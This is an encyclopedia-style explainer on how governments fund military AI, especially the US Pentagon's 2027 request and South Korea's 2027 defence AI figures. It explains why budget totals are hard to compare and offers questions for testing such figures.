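# State funding of military AI and its risks

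## What military AI is and how states pay for it

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks such as recognition, prediction, planning and text generation, for any purpose from logistics to weapons. Governments pay for it directly from defence budgets and indirectly through civilian science and industry budgets, which fund work that armed forces can use. In some countries the civilian money is by far the larger sum. Critics of the spending fear arms races, unreliable systems in combat and faster escalation, and complain that secrecy and weak rules make all of it hard to check. Supporters tend to answer that delay is the greater danger. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying in January 2026 that the security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect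 alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend.

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. In February 2026 its officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The total is a poor guide to spending or danger because it counts a chatbot and a targeting system equally. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so American documents from late 2026 also use that term. It covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

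### The main kinds

Recognition software identifies objects in data from cameras, radar and other sensors. The US Army's C5ISR Center, a state laboratory for sensors and communications, trains models on images of targets in many environments so that drones can find hidden or camouflaged ones. The laboratory has tried this "aided target recognition" with an operational unit, and ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports plans for a live flight test in Arizona. Target recognition was also the top priority among ten US projects that GAO examined, according to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The Army wants sensors with this capability on its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle to track enemy drones. The Space Force wants software that can distinguish disguised weapons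 from ordinary debris in orbit.

A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a person. The Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, grew out of a 2017 project for detecting objects in imagery and video. It now combines sensor feeds, logistics, targeting and fire control, and shows commanders a digital map. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). heise online's *Palantir* notes that the defence department stresses that humans keep control.

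The speed of military AI makes it fair to ask how much control people have over it. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI From the Battlefield to the Back Office* reports that in US Air Force experiments in 2025, two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read them all.

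An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Officials and manufacturers often use the word "autonomous" far more loosely. The US Air Force is buying "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters, and asked for nearly $1 billion for them in its 2027 budget. The jets steer themselves, but whether they count as autonomous weapons depends on whether a pilot must approve each attack, which a budget line doesn't show. LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone that the United States first used in combat in its 2026 campaign against Iran, is similarly hard to classify, because it doesn't select its own target if an operator enters one before launch.

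The nearest American example is still an experiment. The Army plans to test an "autonomous fires battery" (an artillery or missile unit), an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company and several other formations, according to an Army release reposted by Soldier Systems (2026). The Pentagon intends to support such plans with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be set up in late 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026). At the start of December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the first internal deadlines for the command.

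Most soldiers encounter military AI as language models for staff work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website with commercial chatbots, in December 2025, and by the start of September 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, Fortune (2026) reported. That count does not show how often people return to the site. Most of the work is routine. Army recruiters can ask a chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs, and an Army team built another tool that cut the time needed to write a short incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

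Armed forces use AI to run, defend and attack computer networks. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command began building AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for a handful of jobs, and it has since planned a protection team made up of them. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that humans check all of the agents' work for now. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that the command intends to relax these checks as the agents prove reliable. Officers adjust the agents' autonomy from week to week, so it is hard to give a system a permanent classification.

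Logistics covers transport, supply and repair. During the first two weeks of the Iran campaign, specialists at US Transportation Command built roughly 33 small applications. One summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five hours of staff time. About half of the 33 are still in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* attributes all of these numbers to one official. The specialists built the tools inside Maven, the platform commanders also use for targeting, so a payment for Maven funds both logistics and targeting and can't be cleanly divided between them.

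### From research to operation

States fund such systems in stages. The American budget codes, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), are a convenient guide. Basic research (code 6.1) seeks knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", according to the official wording reproduced in *RDT&E Budget Activities*. Next come applied research (6.2), advanced technology development (6.3), prototypes (6.4) and the development of a complete system (6.5). Code 6.6 pays for management, 6.7 for upgrades to systems already in service or about to enter production, and 6.8, which dates from 2021, for software pilots.

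An imaginary target recogniser begins at a university, which studies how a neural network can identify an object when half of it is hidden. An Army laboratory applies the method to thermal images and then tries it on a drone. A company builds a prototype and then a version fit for production. The purchasing budget takes over only after that, followed by years of payments for operation and upgrades.

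Most of the research and development money goes to the later stages. In 2024 the first three codes received $21.5 billion, or 15 percent of the Pentagon's main research and development account. Classified research is counted under 6.7 in this breakdown, so a total for "military research" based on the first three codes leaves it out.

Many projects stall between trial and purchase. In America, a system that becomes a "program of record" gets an established place in the budget. In 2026 Maven was on course to become one, and Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, wrote in a memo that the status would provide "stable funding". Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said combat data had made the same step much more likely for LUCAS, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

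Operating military AI is also expensive. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for the War Data Platform, covering data operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and a service desk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

Software does not fit this sequence well. A tank is mostly finished when it leaves the factory, whereas Army Cyber Command retrains its AI agents while they are in use. Two officials acting in good faith could record that retraining differently, one as development and the other as operation, so two countries doing the same work can end up with different totals for "AI research".

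### The instruments

Grants pay for research without requiring a finished product, which suits universities. In 2022, universities received nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money, about $1.56 billion through grants and other kinds of funding. The Pentagon also supplies 46 percent of federal funding for university research in computer and information sciences.

The Pentagon has signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs the Grok chatbot, and has also awarded contracts to Google and Anthropic. Government staff at state laboratories such as the C5ISR Center do part of the work themselves, and can also adapt a company's product or test its claims.

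Loans and equity work differently, since the state may get its money back. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, the White House's 2027 request included $20.2 billion for the Office of Strategic Capital, which uses federal credit to attract private investors, and $1 billion for a new fund that would make long-term investments in "foundational technologies" and supply chains. Little of this money has to go to AI. Headlines often add money lent to money spent, although the loans may be repaid.

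Finally, a state can rent AI that companies already sell. Through GenAI.mil, for example, the department pays for access to commercial models that it did not have to develop. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes purchases that an agency directs from purchases that vendors drive. Vendor-driven purchases are harder to trace because, if a supplier adds an AI feature to software that an agency already rents, the budget may not include a line for AI.

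### Request, approval and spending

A budget request is the amount a government asks its legislature to approve. The legislature may grant more, less or something else, and its approval gives the government legal authority to commit money. Officials then sign contracts, and the treasury pays the bills as work arrives, sometimes years later. Suppose a ministry asks for 100 million for drone software. Parliament approves 80 million, the ministry signs contracts for 60 million within the year, and the treasury pays out 25 million. A journalist could report any of these four figures as "spending on military AI". A fifth figure is the contract ceiling, such as "up to $200 million", which is the most a customer may order. The actual bill can be far smaller.

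The American request for 2027 shows why this matters. It includes $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link commanders, sensors and weapons. Of that, $46 billion is a multi-year sum that Congress would have to pass in a separate budget bill, outside the ordinary annual vote. If Congress passed the annual budget but not the separate bill, the total would fall by nearly four-fifths. Even if it passed both, the $46 billion would cover more than one year. South Korea's figures for 2027 should be read with the same care, because no government can yet report a full year's spending for 2027.

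### From Strategic Computing to private laboratories

The state was the main funder of AI in the United States for the field's first decades. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky research with possible military uses, supported university AI laboratories from the 1960s onward. According to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), about 10 percent of the agency's budget historically went to computer science, and most of the rest went to ordnance and aerospace.

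The Strategic Computing Initiative was DARPA's largest investment in AI in that era. DARPA spent over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993 to advance chips, computer architectures and AI software together, according to War on the Rocks. Planners drew the programme as a pyramid, with the technology at the base and military applications at the top. They chose three applications that the new technology might plausibly support and that would interest the armed services, according to the Good Science Project. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to assist in the cockpit, and the Navy battle management software. The applications were partly meant to advance the research by giving engineers something definite to build.

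The self-driving vehicle and the pilot's associate in DARPA's Strategic Computing program fell short of the integrated intelligence that the agency wanted, and researchers went back to separate problems such as vision, speech and planning. The program did produce some results, including work on parallel computers such as the Connection Machine, which Roland describes in *Strategic Computing* (2002). But a billion dollars and a list of military needs could not produce abilities that were beyond the science of the time. DARPA met the same limit in 2004, when it invited teams to race driverless vehicles across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. According to DARPA, none finished.

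Private firms have since taken the lead because they had the data, the computing power and the paying customers. Industry reportedly invested over $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to GAO. That is more than eleven times what the Pentagon put into its three early research stages across all fields of science that year, though the comparison is rough because corporate investment includes much besides research. The entire ten-year cost of Strategic Computing, not adjusted for inflation, equals about a day and a half of industry's 2024 investment.

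When the state lost its lead in AI, it also lost some control over the technology. In 1983 DARPA could write the research plan and pay others to carry it out. A company with other customers can set conditions, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company asked for oversight safeguards on its Pentagon work. Armed forces now use models that companies built for office workers and programmers, while governments support the same chips, laboratories and companies to benefit industry, health or science.

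## What counts as defence AI spending in South Korea

South Korea's government asked for 73.28 trillion won (about $54 billion) for defence in 2027, and the National Assembly approved 72.66 trillion on 2 December 2026. How much of the budget counts as AI spending depends on the definition. In the first three days of September, officials and reporters variously put the AI share of the government's proposal at 361 billion, 772.7 billion and 1.2 trillion won. The figures differ because they cover different sets of projects.

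### A larger total on a new basis

The Assembly cut 814.4 billion won from the proposal and added 192.6 billion, according to Segye Ilbo (2026). More than half of the cuts, 468.9 billion won, came from using a lower exchange rate for foreign purchases. The Assembly priced them at 1,360 won to the dollar instead of 1,490 because the won had risen, as 이 (2026) reported in *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정*.

The government also changed what the total includes. The older headline figure covered only general-account money for running the armed forces and for developing and buying weapons. *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years*, from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, lists this as 65.86 trillion won for 2026. 오 (2026), a defence reporter at the news agency Newspim, explained that from 2027 the government also counts special accounts, funds and the agency that drafts conscripts. The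 military pension fund moves from the welfare budget into the defence total, according to 이 (2026), a reporter at the Seoul Shinmun. Counted this way, the 2026 budget is 67.70 trillion won, and the approved budget for 2027 is 7.3 percent larger.

Comparing the 2026 figure from the ministry's table with the 2027 figure from December's newspapers gives an increase of 10.3 percent. The proposed increase was 8.2 percent on the new basis and 9.0 percent on the old one, so the change of basis made the budget look bigger but its growth look slower.

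American pressure gives Seoul a reason to count more items as defence spending. The two governments have agreed that South Korea will raise defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP, and the Seoul Shinmun reports that Seoul plans to achieve part of the increase by moving items into the defence budget. The ministry denied that it had added the conscription agency for this purpose and pointed out that the agency's budget is too small to matter. The figures so far support the ministry. The new way of counting adds 1.84 trillion won to the 2026 total, less than 0.1 percent of GDP, and the 2027 proposal is more than one percentage point short of the target.

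### Rival figures for AI

The table gives amounts in billions of won. The shares compare each proposed amount with the proposed defence budget.

| Category | 2026 | 2027 proposed | Share of proposed budget | 2027 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Defence AI" programme | 160 | 361 | 0.49% | – |
| AI with manned-unmanned systems | 496.8 | 772.7 | 1.05% | 721.3 |
| AI, robots and drones | about 800 | about 1,200 | 1.6% | – |
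| Drones and defences against drones | about 680 | 806.1 | 1.10% | 774.6 |

The "Defence AI" programme is a new budget heading. It funds legged robots and unmanned ground vehicles that collect training data, a data platform, and research hubs. Its budget more than doubles, which 오 attributes to the new robot trials and to the ministry's decision to move some existing IT and force budget lines under the new heading.

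Relabelling of this kind makes growth hard to measure. Suppose a ministry spends 100 billion on computer networks and 20 billion on AI. The next year it files 30 billion of the network money under AI, because the networks carry data for AI models. Its AI budget rises by 150 percent without giving its soldiers anything new. This is not necessarily dishonest, but a fair comparison would apply the new grouping to the earlier year as well. If the 160 billion won for 2026 already followed the new grouping in full, regrouping could not have contributed to the growth. 오's explanation therefore suggests that part of the increase is relabelled existing spending, though how much cannot be calculated from the totals alone.

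"Manned-unmanned systems" combine soldiers or crewed equipment with robots, drones and other uncrewed machines. The ministry proposed 772.7 billion won ($568 million) for these and for AI-based systems, up 55.5 percent, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). The Assembly's cuts reduced the increase to 45.2 percent. The category makes up 0.99 percent of the approved defence budget.

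Some of these machines may contain little AI. A soldier can steer a bomb-disposal robot by remote control, for example. The 2026 proposal split the money for manned-unmanned systems among 17 projects, including bomb-disposal robots, an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle and an unmanned boat, according to Dong-Ilbo's *보병 앞에 폭탄제거 로봇… 'AI 무인화' 가는 첫걸음* (2025). For 2027 the government proposed 169.9 billion won for the bomb-disposal robots alone, which is 22 percent of the manned-unmanned category if the ministry still counts them in it.

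The 2026 baseline has also changed, from the 340.2 billion won that Dong-A Ilbo reported for the 17 projects to the 496.8 billion the ministry now gives. The difference of 156.6 billion is close to the 160 billion now listed under the Defence AI programme for 2026, so the ministry may have added the programme to the older category. That is a guess from the arithmetic, and the Assembly's changes to the 2026 budget could also explain some of the gap. Comparing the 2027 proposal with the older figure gives growth of 127 percent instead of 55.5 percent.

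The 1.2 trillion won is the hardest figure to check. *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영* (최, 2026) describes it as investment in manned-unmanned systems that use AI, robots and drones. The two items it names, border surveillance and the bomb-disposal robots, total 219.9 billion won, less than a fifth of the figure. A longer list by OhmyNews (2026) includes AI trials, other robots, drones and defences against drones. Even if all the items on that list belong to the 1.2 trillion won, they add up to only about half of it.

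The categories also cannot be added together. The total for AI and manned-unmanned systems plus the separate total for drones comes to almost 1.58 trillion won, well above the figure that supposedly covers AI, robots and drones together. An AI-guided drone could be counted in either category or in both.

AI spending is rising while the overall budget for military research is barely growing. *방사청, 내년 예산 22조7224억원 편성* (오, 2026) reports that the government proposed 5.89 trillion won for defence research and development in 2027, 0.9 percent more than in 2026, while spending on weapons purchases would grow by 19.4 percent. Within the research budget, funding for developing weapon systems would fall slightly.

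### What the money buys

In September, the government proposed 50 billion won, up from 5.1 billion, to upgrade the guard system along the border fence with North Korea, one of the most striking increases that month. 오's *GOP 철책 대신 AI·로봇* describes how an Army division there has been trying out AI surveillance that analyses images from cameras and thermal sensors, and four-legged robots that patrol while soldiers control them from the rear.

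The upgrade then failed its tests. The military ended a first round early in 2025 because the equipment missed key requirements. 박 reports in *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나* that the military invited bids again and tested equipment from two companies, and that every system had defects. The Assembly's Defence Committee told the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the country's weapons buyer, to rewrite the requirements to suit field conditions. The Assembly cut 44.9 billion won from the upgrade, leaving about as much as in 2026. If the upgrade falls under the category for AI and manned-unmanned systems, its failure explains most of the 51.4 billion won cut from that category between proposal and approval.

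A simpler border project, unattended ground sensors, did better. The Assembly more than doubled the money for them, from 6.7 billion won to 14.9 billion, 박 reported in *KF-21 무장·아파치 성능개량 추가 예산 무산*. Each set has 30 vibration sensors, six infrared sensors and three cameras, plus relays and terminals. 박 writes in *핵잠 사업이 '장보고-Ⅲ 배치Ⅲ'…70조 국방예산 뜯어보니* that a platoon leader receives the alerts and passes them to the company commander, who can call for mortar fire. Although the military decided in 2009 that it needed the sensors, the Seoul Shinmun lists them with the investments in AI and drones.

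D.AX is a new set of trials of "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. It will test robots in transport, guarding bases and handling dangerous materials, the tasks where the ministry hopes to free the most soldiers for other duties. The government proposed 43 billion won for the trials, and the Assembly approved 28.5 billion.

The ministry is also opening five hubs where the armed forces work with universities. The first, led by Ajou University, opened in October 2026 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It will collect data and train humanoid and legged robots to carry supplies, clear mines and dispose of explosives, according to 오's *국방부, 첫 '국방 AX 거점' 판교에 개소*. Korea University will work with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on command and control, using classified data. Seoul National University will help the Air Force with automatic target identification. KAIST, which foreign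 researchers threatened to boycott in 2018 over a joint laboratory with an arms maker, will study AI agents for the Army.

The proposal set aside 7 billion won for AI tailored to each service, including Navy command and control and Air Force operations. That is about one twenty-fourth of the money for bomb-disposal robots, though a mistake in command software could affect a whole operation.

Drones receive more, but much of the money is for defending against them. According to *드론·대드론에 8000억…한국군 중복투자 우려* (박, 2026), the proposal included 64 billion won for buying reconnaissance and attack drones, 294.4 billion for counter-drone systems and 299.4 billion for both drone and counter-drone technology. The government also wanted 50 billion won for about 17,000 commercial drones for soldiers to practise on, which count as drone spending whether or not they contain any AI.

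The swarm drone project is closer to an autonomous weapon. A command post will send target data to a launch vehicle. The drones will then fly to the target area by separate routes, circle it, recognise targets and strike them automatically. If nobody has to approve the strikes, the swarm will be an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

The proposal allocated 100 million won to this project, including 40 million for prototypes of the drones and their ground communications. The Assembly raised the amount to 15.1 billion won to reduce the share of the cost that the companies building the prototypes would have to pay. Development as a whole is expected to cost 106.4 billion won. The proposal also allocated 16.7 billion won to an uncrewed combat boat that is expected to cost 898.6 billion won by 2036. A project's first-year budget can therefore be a small fraction of its total cost.

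The approved budget also includes 56.5 billion won for defence chips, which 이 calls the core "brain" of AI weapons. The ministry announced the chip money separately from the 772.7 billion won for AI and manned-unmanned systems. Under that split, the AI figure excludes the processors that run AI weapons but may include remotely steered robots.

The government will spend 40 billion won by 2027 on the AX Sprint, a set of 20 projects that adapt private-sector AI for the armed forces, according to *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (Kim, 2026). The projects test the technology in military units and then spread what works. A group led by Samsung SDS is building a military smartphone that controls drones from different manufacturers and translates conversations with American troops. Other projects forecast weather, predict when equipment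 will fail or turn drone footage into three-dimensional maps. The 40 billion won covers more than one year, so it should not be added to the annual figures for 2027.

### The much larger civilian budget

President Lee Jae Myung proposed 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) for AI, chips, data centres and physical AI in his budget speech on 2 November, nearly double the amount for 2026. The plan includes 4.7 trillion won for "frontier" models meant to compete with the best in the world, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). This civilian budget is about 28 times the 772.7 billion won that the ministry proposed for AI and manned-unmanned systems.

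The ratio is reliable only to an order of magnitude. It becomes 59 to 1 if the Defence AI programme is used as the defence figure, and 18 to 1 if the 1.2 trillion won figure is used. The civilian total is also uncertain. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026) reports that the science ministry's 9.42 trillion won is 57 percent of all government AI spending in the proposal, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won and a ratio of 21 to 1. The president's larger figure probably includes chip support that the AI count leaves out. If a count of all government AI spending includes the defence ministry's projects, those projects are counted on both sides of the ratio.

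Even the official counts of the government's AI budget for 2026 differ. *AI에 나랏돈 10조…'집행 성적표'가 관건* (김, 2026) reported that the National Assembly Budget Office put it at 9.9 trillion won across 738 projects. That was the first year for which the government made an official count. ZDNet Korea's *AI 예산 10조원 돌파했지만* (2026) gave 10.1 trillion. The difference is larger than the entire Defence AI programme that year.

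Civilian budgets also contain existing spending under new names. For 2027 the government proposed a Future Response Fund to invest extra tax revenue from the chip boom, with 45.4 trillion won for projects. The Budget Office found that 58.4 percent of this was for existing projects that the government had moved or regrouped, according to Segye Ilbo's *사업비 45조 중 신규사업 19조뿐* (2026). The fund's AI projects include a free chatbot service for the whole population.

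Some defence money serves civilian technology. The government wants a chip cluster on the site of the Gwangju air base, so the defence proposal included 316.9 billion won to move the base's functions elsewhere temporarily, nearly as much as it included for the Defence AI programme. The Assembly then added 92.5 billion won for the move.

Most of the money for frontier models will buy computing power. The science ministry proposed 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 advanced Nvidia processors, 800 billion for training data and 25 billion for training specialists, which add up to about the president's 4.7 trillion. The Assembly approved 4.6 trillion for processors, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

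The government intends to put a national model to military use. In January 2026 the science and defence ministries and the presidential AI strategy committee agreed to build defence AI on the domestic models that the state already subsidises. They also planned to give the companies' teams non-secret defence data and later to develop a defence-specific version, according to ZDNet Korea's *국방 안보, 'K-AI'로 무장* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *국가AI전략위, 한화그룹 방문* (2026) reported that in March the committee listed a "defence foundation model" among its core tasks.

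These promises concern the older model project, in which several companies compete for support. The 4.7 trillion won is for a newer, more ambitious project. The science ministry is considering linking the two after the next round of the competition in early 2027. If it does, the armed forces could benefit from processors and data outside the defence budget. It would still be wrong to count all 4.7 trillion as military spending, because the same model would also serve offices, schools and hospitals.

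### The government's reasons

The Ministry of National Defense's main argument for military AI is that South Korea is running out of conscripts. The country's standing forces numbered 650,000 in 2010 and will shrink to about 350,000 by 2040, according to a forecast cited by Dong-A Ilbo. In the ministry's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), Ahn Gyu-back, then the defence minister, responds to the decline by calling AI "no longer optional but an essential element of military strength".

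This reason fits the D.AX trials and the border robots well, since guarding and transport tie up many soldiers. But machines can relieve soldiers only if they work, and the border tests failed. To help fill the gap, the government will also increase the number of part-time reservists who serve regularly from 3,700 to 7,000 and try out civilian guards at a few sites, with soldiers on call for emergencies.

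The second reason is North Korea. The ministry cites the North's nuclear weapons and missiles. North Korea also claims to be developing AI weapons and recently displayed a range of drones. South Korea is spending on lasers, jammers and drone detection, which address that threat more directly than office software does.

The ministry also wants to take over wartime command. Currently, an American general would lead the two countries' combined forces in a war, and President Lee wants a South Korean to have that role before his term ends. *South Korea's defence budget to exceed USD50 billion for first time* (P and Sankar, 2026) lists new radios and a wartime intelligence network among the preparations.

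However, command transfer explains little of the AI spending. The Assembly approved 11.92 trillion won for the transfer and for greater self-reliance, more than 16 times the amount for AI and manned-unmanned systems. Much of that larger sum goes to fighter jets, missile defence and initial work on a nuclear-powered submarine.

### Criticism at home

The Assembly's Defence Committee supports more drones but worries about waste. In its review of the proposal, which 박 obtained, the reviewers warn that the ministry, DAPA and the individual services may each develop or buy similar small drones. Drones from different projects would need separate spare parts, repairs and training, and might not be able to exchange data. The reviewers call for common software and communications, a long-term purchasing plan and tests under realistic conditions, including radio jamming. According to 박, even military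 officials struggle to keep track of all the drone projects, so the ministry may not be able to produce an accurate total for AI either.

Industry complains that the government neglects domestic products. DAPA requested 8.8 billion won for an unmanned ground vehicle by the South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace, but the government proposed 350 million. It kept 38.4 billion of the 40.3 billion won requested for medium-range attack drones from abroad, according to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026). Yoo Yong-won, an opposition lawmaker, called the response to drone warfare too slow.

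The comparison became outdated in December, when the Assembly cut the budget for the attack drones to 100 million won. The Defence Committee had pointed to delays after the Army took over the project from another command, and a DAPA official told 박 that the agency and the supplier disagreed about how to test the weapon. DAPA now plans to study whether to develop the drone at home or buy it abroad. The Assembly had good reason to withhold money for equipment that was not ready, whichever country it came from.

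In January 2026 Yoo and a lawmaker from the governing party introduced a bill to promote defence AI, which the country's general AI law exempts. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, criticised the bill for naming no forbidden systems, for requiring human involvement in life-threatening decisions without explaining how to ensure it, and for filling the supervising committee with people from the armed forces and the arms industry. Other opponents reject the build-up altogether. At a protest in central Seoul in April, peace groups urged the government to cut military spending and said weapons tests and shows of force by both Koreas were blocking peace.

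### How to test an "AI budget" figure

Five questions help with any such figure, in South Korea or elsewhere:

1. Is it a request, an approved amount or money already spent, and how many years does it cover?
2. Which projects does it include, and which of them actually depend on AI?
3. Did the government use the same definition for the earlier year?
4. How much of the increase did it move from other budget headings?
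5. Does the figure overlap with the one beside it?

The 772.7 billion won figure for 2027 does poorly on this test. The Assembly later cut this request, which probably includes robots with little AI, and the 2026 figure has changed since the government first proposed that year's budget. The better figure to quote is 721.3 billion won, the amount approved for AI and uncrewed systems together.

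## How the United States, China and Europe divide civilian and military AI funding

The United States mainly buys AI from private companies. They develop it for commercial customers, and the Pentagon pays for access, adaptations or military versions. China tries to join civilian and military research, industry and procurement under a policy called military-civil fusion. European Union law keeps the funds for civilian and defence research separate. South Korea, by contrast, pays for most of its AI through civilian ministries and hopes to pass some of the results to its armed forces.

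The three funding systems overlap in practice. The Pentagon funds university research, many Chinese AI firms never sell to the army, and European defence ministries buy from private companies much as the Pentagon does. The main difference is who decides whether a civilian technology goes to the military. In the United States, that depends largely on the company and its contract. In China, the party leadership has made such transfers a national goal, and in the EU, a project's legal purpose determines which fund may pay for it.

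### The American request for 2027

For 2027, the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in "discretionary" money, which Congress grants through annual spending bills, and $350 billion in "mandatory" money, which Congress grants through other laws. The White House wanted to use reconciliation for the mandatory money, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster.

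The mandatory part included $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". The table shows how the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it, in billions of dollars.

| Part of the request | Amount | Budget account |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against drones | 53.6 | Research (prototypes) |
| AI computing | 46.0 | Purchases (33.7) and operations (12.3) |
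| "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 | Research (prototypes) |
| Pilot projects | 0.5 | Research (system development) |

Much of the drone money has little to do with AI. Only $4.5 billion, or 8 percent, is for the software and control systems that let autonomous machines work together. The largest item, $16.9 billion, buys uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles. Another $14.4 billion would protect more than 250 sites against hostile drones. Logistics takes $13.5 billion, which covers leased sites and thousands of container platforms, and the last $4.3 billion pays for operators, exercises and upkeep.

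The Pentagon's offices now buy clusters of AI processors separately, which the department considers wasteful. The $46 billion for computing would instead fund regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some of them next to the commands that run military operations, and smaller units in containers for use in the field. Officials describe this as government-owned infrastructure, but part of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run. The plan also mentions joint investment with other agencies, so civilian departments may use some of the computers.

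Little is public about the $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence". The department describes it in one sentence about speeding up "disruptive capabilities" and notes that the details are classified. The $500 million for pilot projects would go toward automating work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

### A drone office with a research budget

The drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a good test of how buying from private industry works. The Pentagon created the group in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones. Jules Hurst, then the department's acting budget chief, called it a "pathfinder". Its staff test companies' drones and the software that coordinates them, and tell the companies during the tests what needs fixing, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials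 broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The armed services are then supposed to carry out many of the programmes.

DAWG received $225.9 million in 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, about as much as South Korea's government proposed spending on its entire armed forces.

News reports gave the drone request as either $53.6 billion or $54.6 billion, and both figures are correct. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $53.6 billion in mandatory money for the group and another $1 billion in the regular budget. The department's line items show the entire $53.6 billion for its "Drone Dominance" initiative on a single line under the group's name, so adding the initiative to the group's budget counts the same money twice.

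The increase from $225.9 million, more than 24,000 percent, greatly overstates the growth in drone spending because most drone money in 2026 went through other offices. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought $16.5 billion for autonomous systems and counter-drone equipment in 2026 and more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons in 2027. The two categories may not match exactly, but by these wider totals the request grew a little more than fourfold.

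The choice of account is also odd, because all $53.6 billion, including $16.9 billion for buying equipment, is in the research and development budget under the code for prototypes. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who oversees force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, defended this at the April budget briefing. He argued that drone technology changes within weeks, so the department will buy successive improvements instead of one fixed design. He said research money can pay for items, though "you just typically don't buy a large lot" of any one thing.

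Whitney's argument works for small batches of many different models, but at a hypothetical price of $50,000 each, $16.9 billion would buy more than 330,000 drones. The same research budget line would also pay for leased warehouses and operator training, which a reader would expect to find under operations.

The Pentagon requested $343.7 billion for its research, development and testing account in 2027, 16 percent of it for DAWG. Using that account to measure AI research would count container platforms and anti-drone interceptors but leave out all $46 billion for AI computing, which is split between purchases and operations.

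### What Congress had approved by December

By 5 December 2026, Congress had approved none of the $102.5 billion. All of it depended on a reconciliation bill that never came close to passing at the size the Pentagon wanted.

A reconciliation bill can advance only after both chambers adopt the same budget resolution. The House adopted one in July by 216 to 214. That resolution let the House Armed Services Committee add at most $60 billion to the deficit over ten years, compared with the $350 billion requested, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Even if the committee had spent the full $60 billion on drones and AI, that would have covered less than three-fifths of the $102.5 billion. A Senate committee proposed the same limit, but the full Senate never adopted a resolution.

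In October Hegseth promised to keep pushing for at least $350 billion for defense through reconciliation "regardless of what happens in the midterms" (Defense Daily, *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November. Republicans keep their majorities until 3 January 2027, so they could in theory still pass a bill alone. But on 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said the administration was not considering reconciliation for the following year and would look for "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

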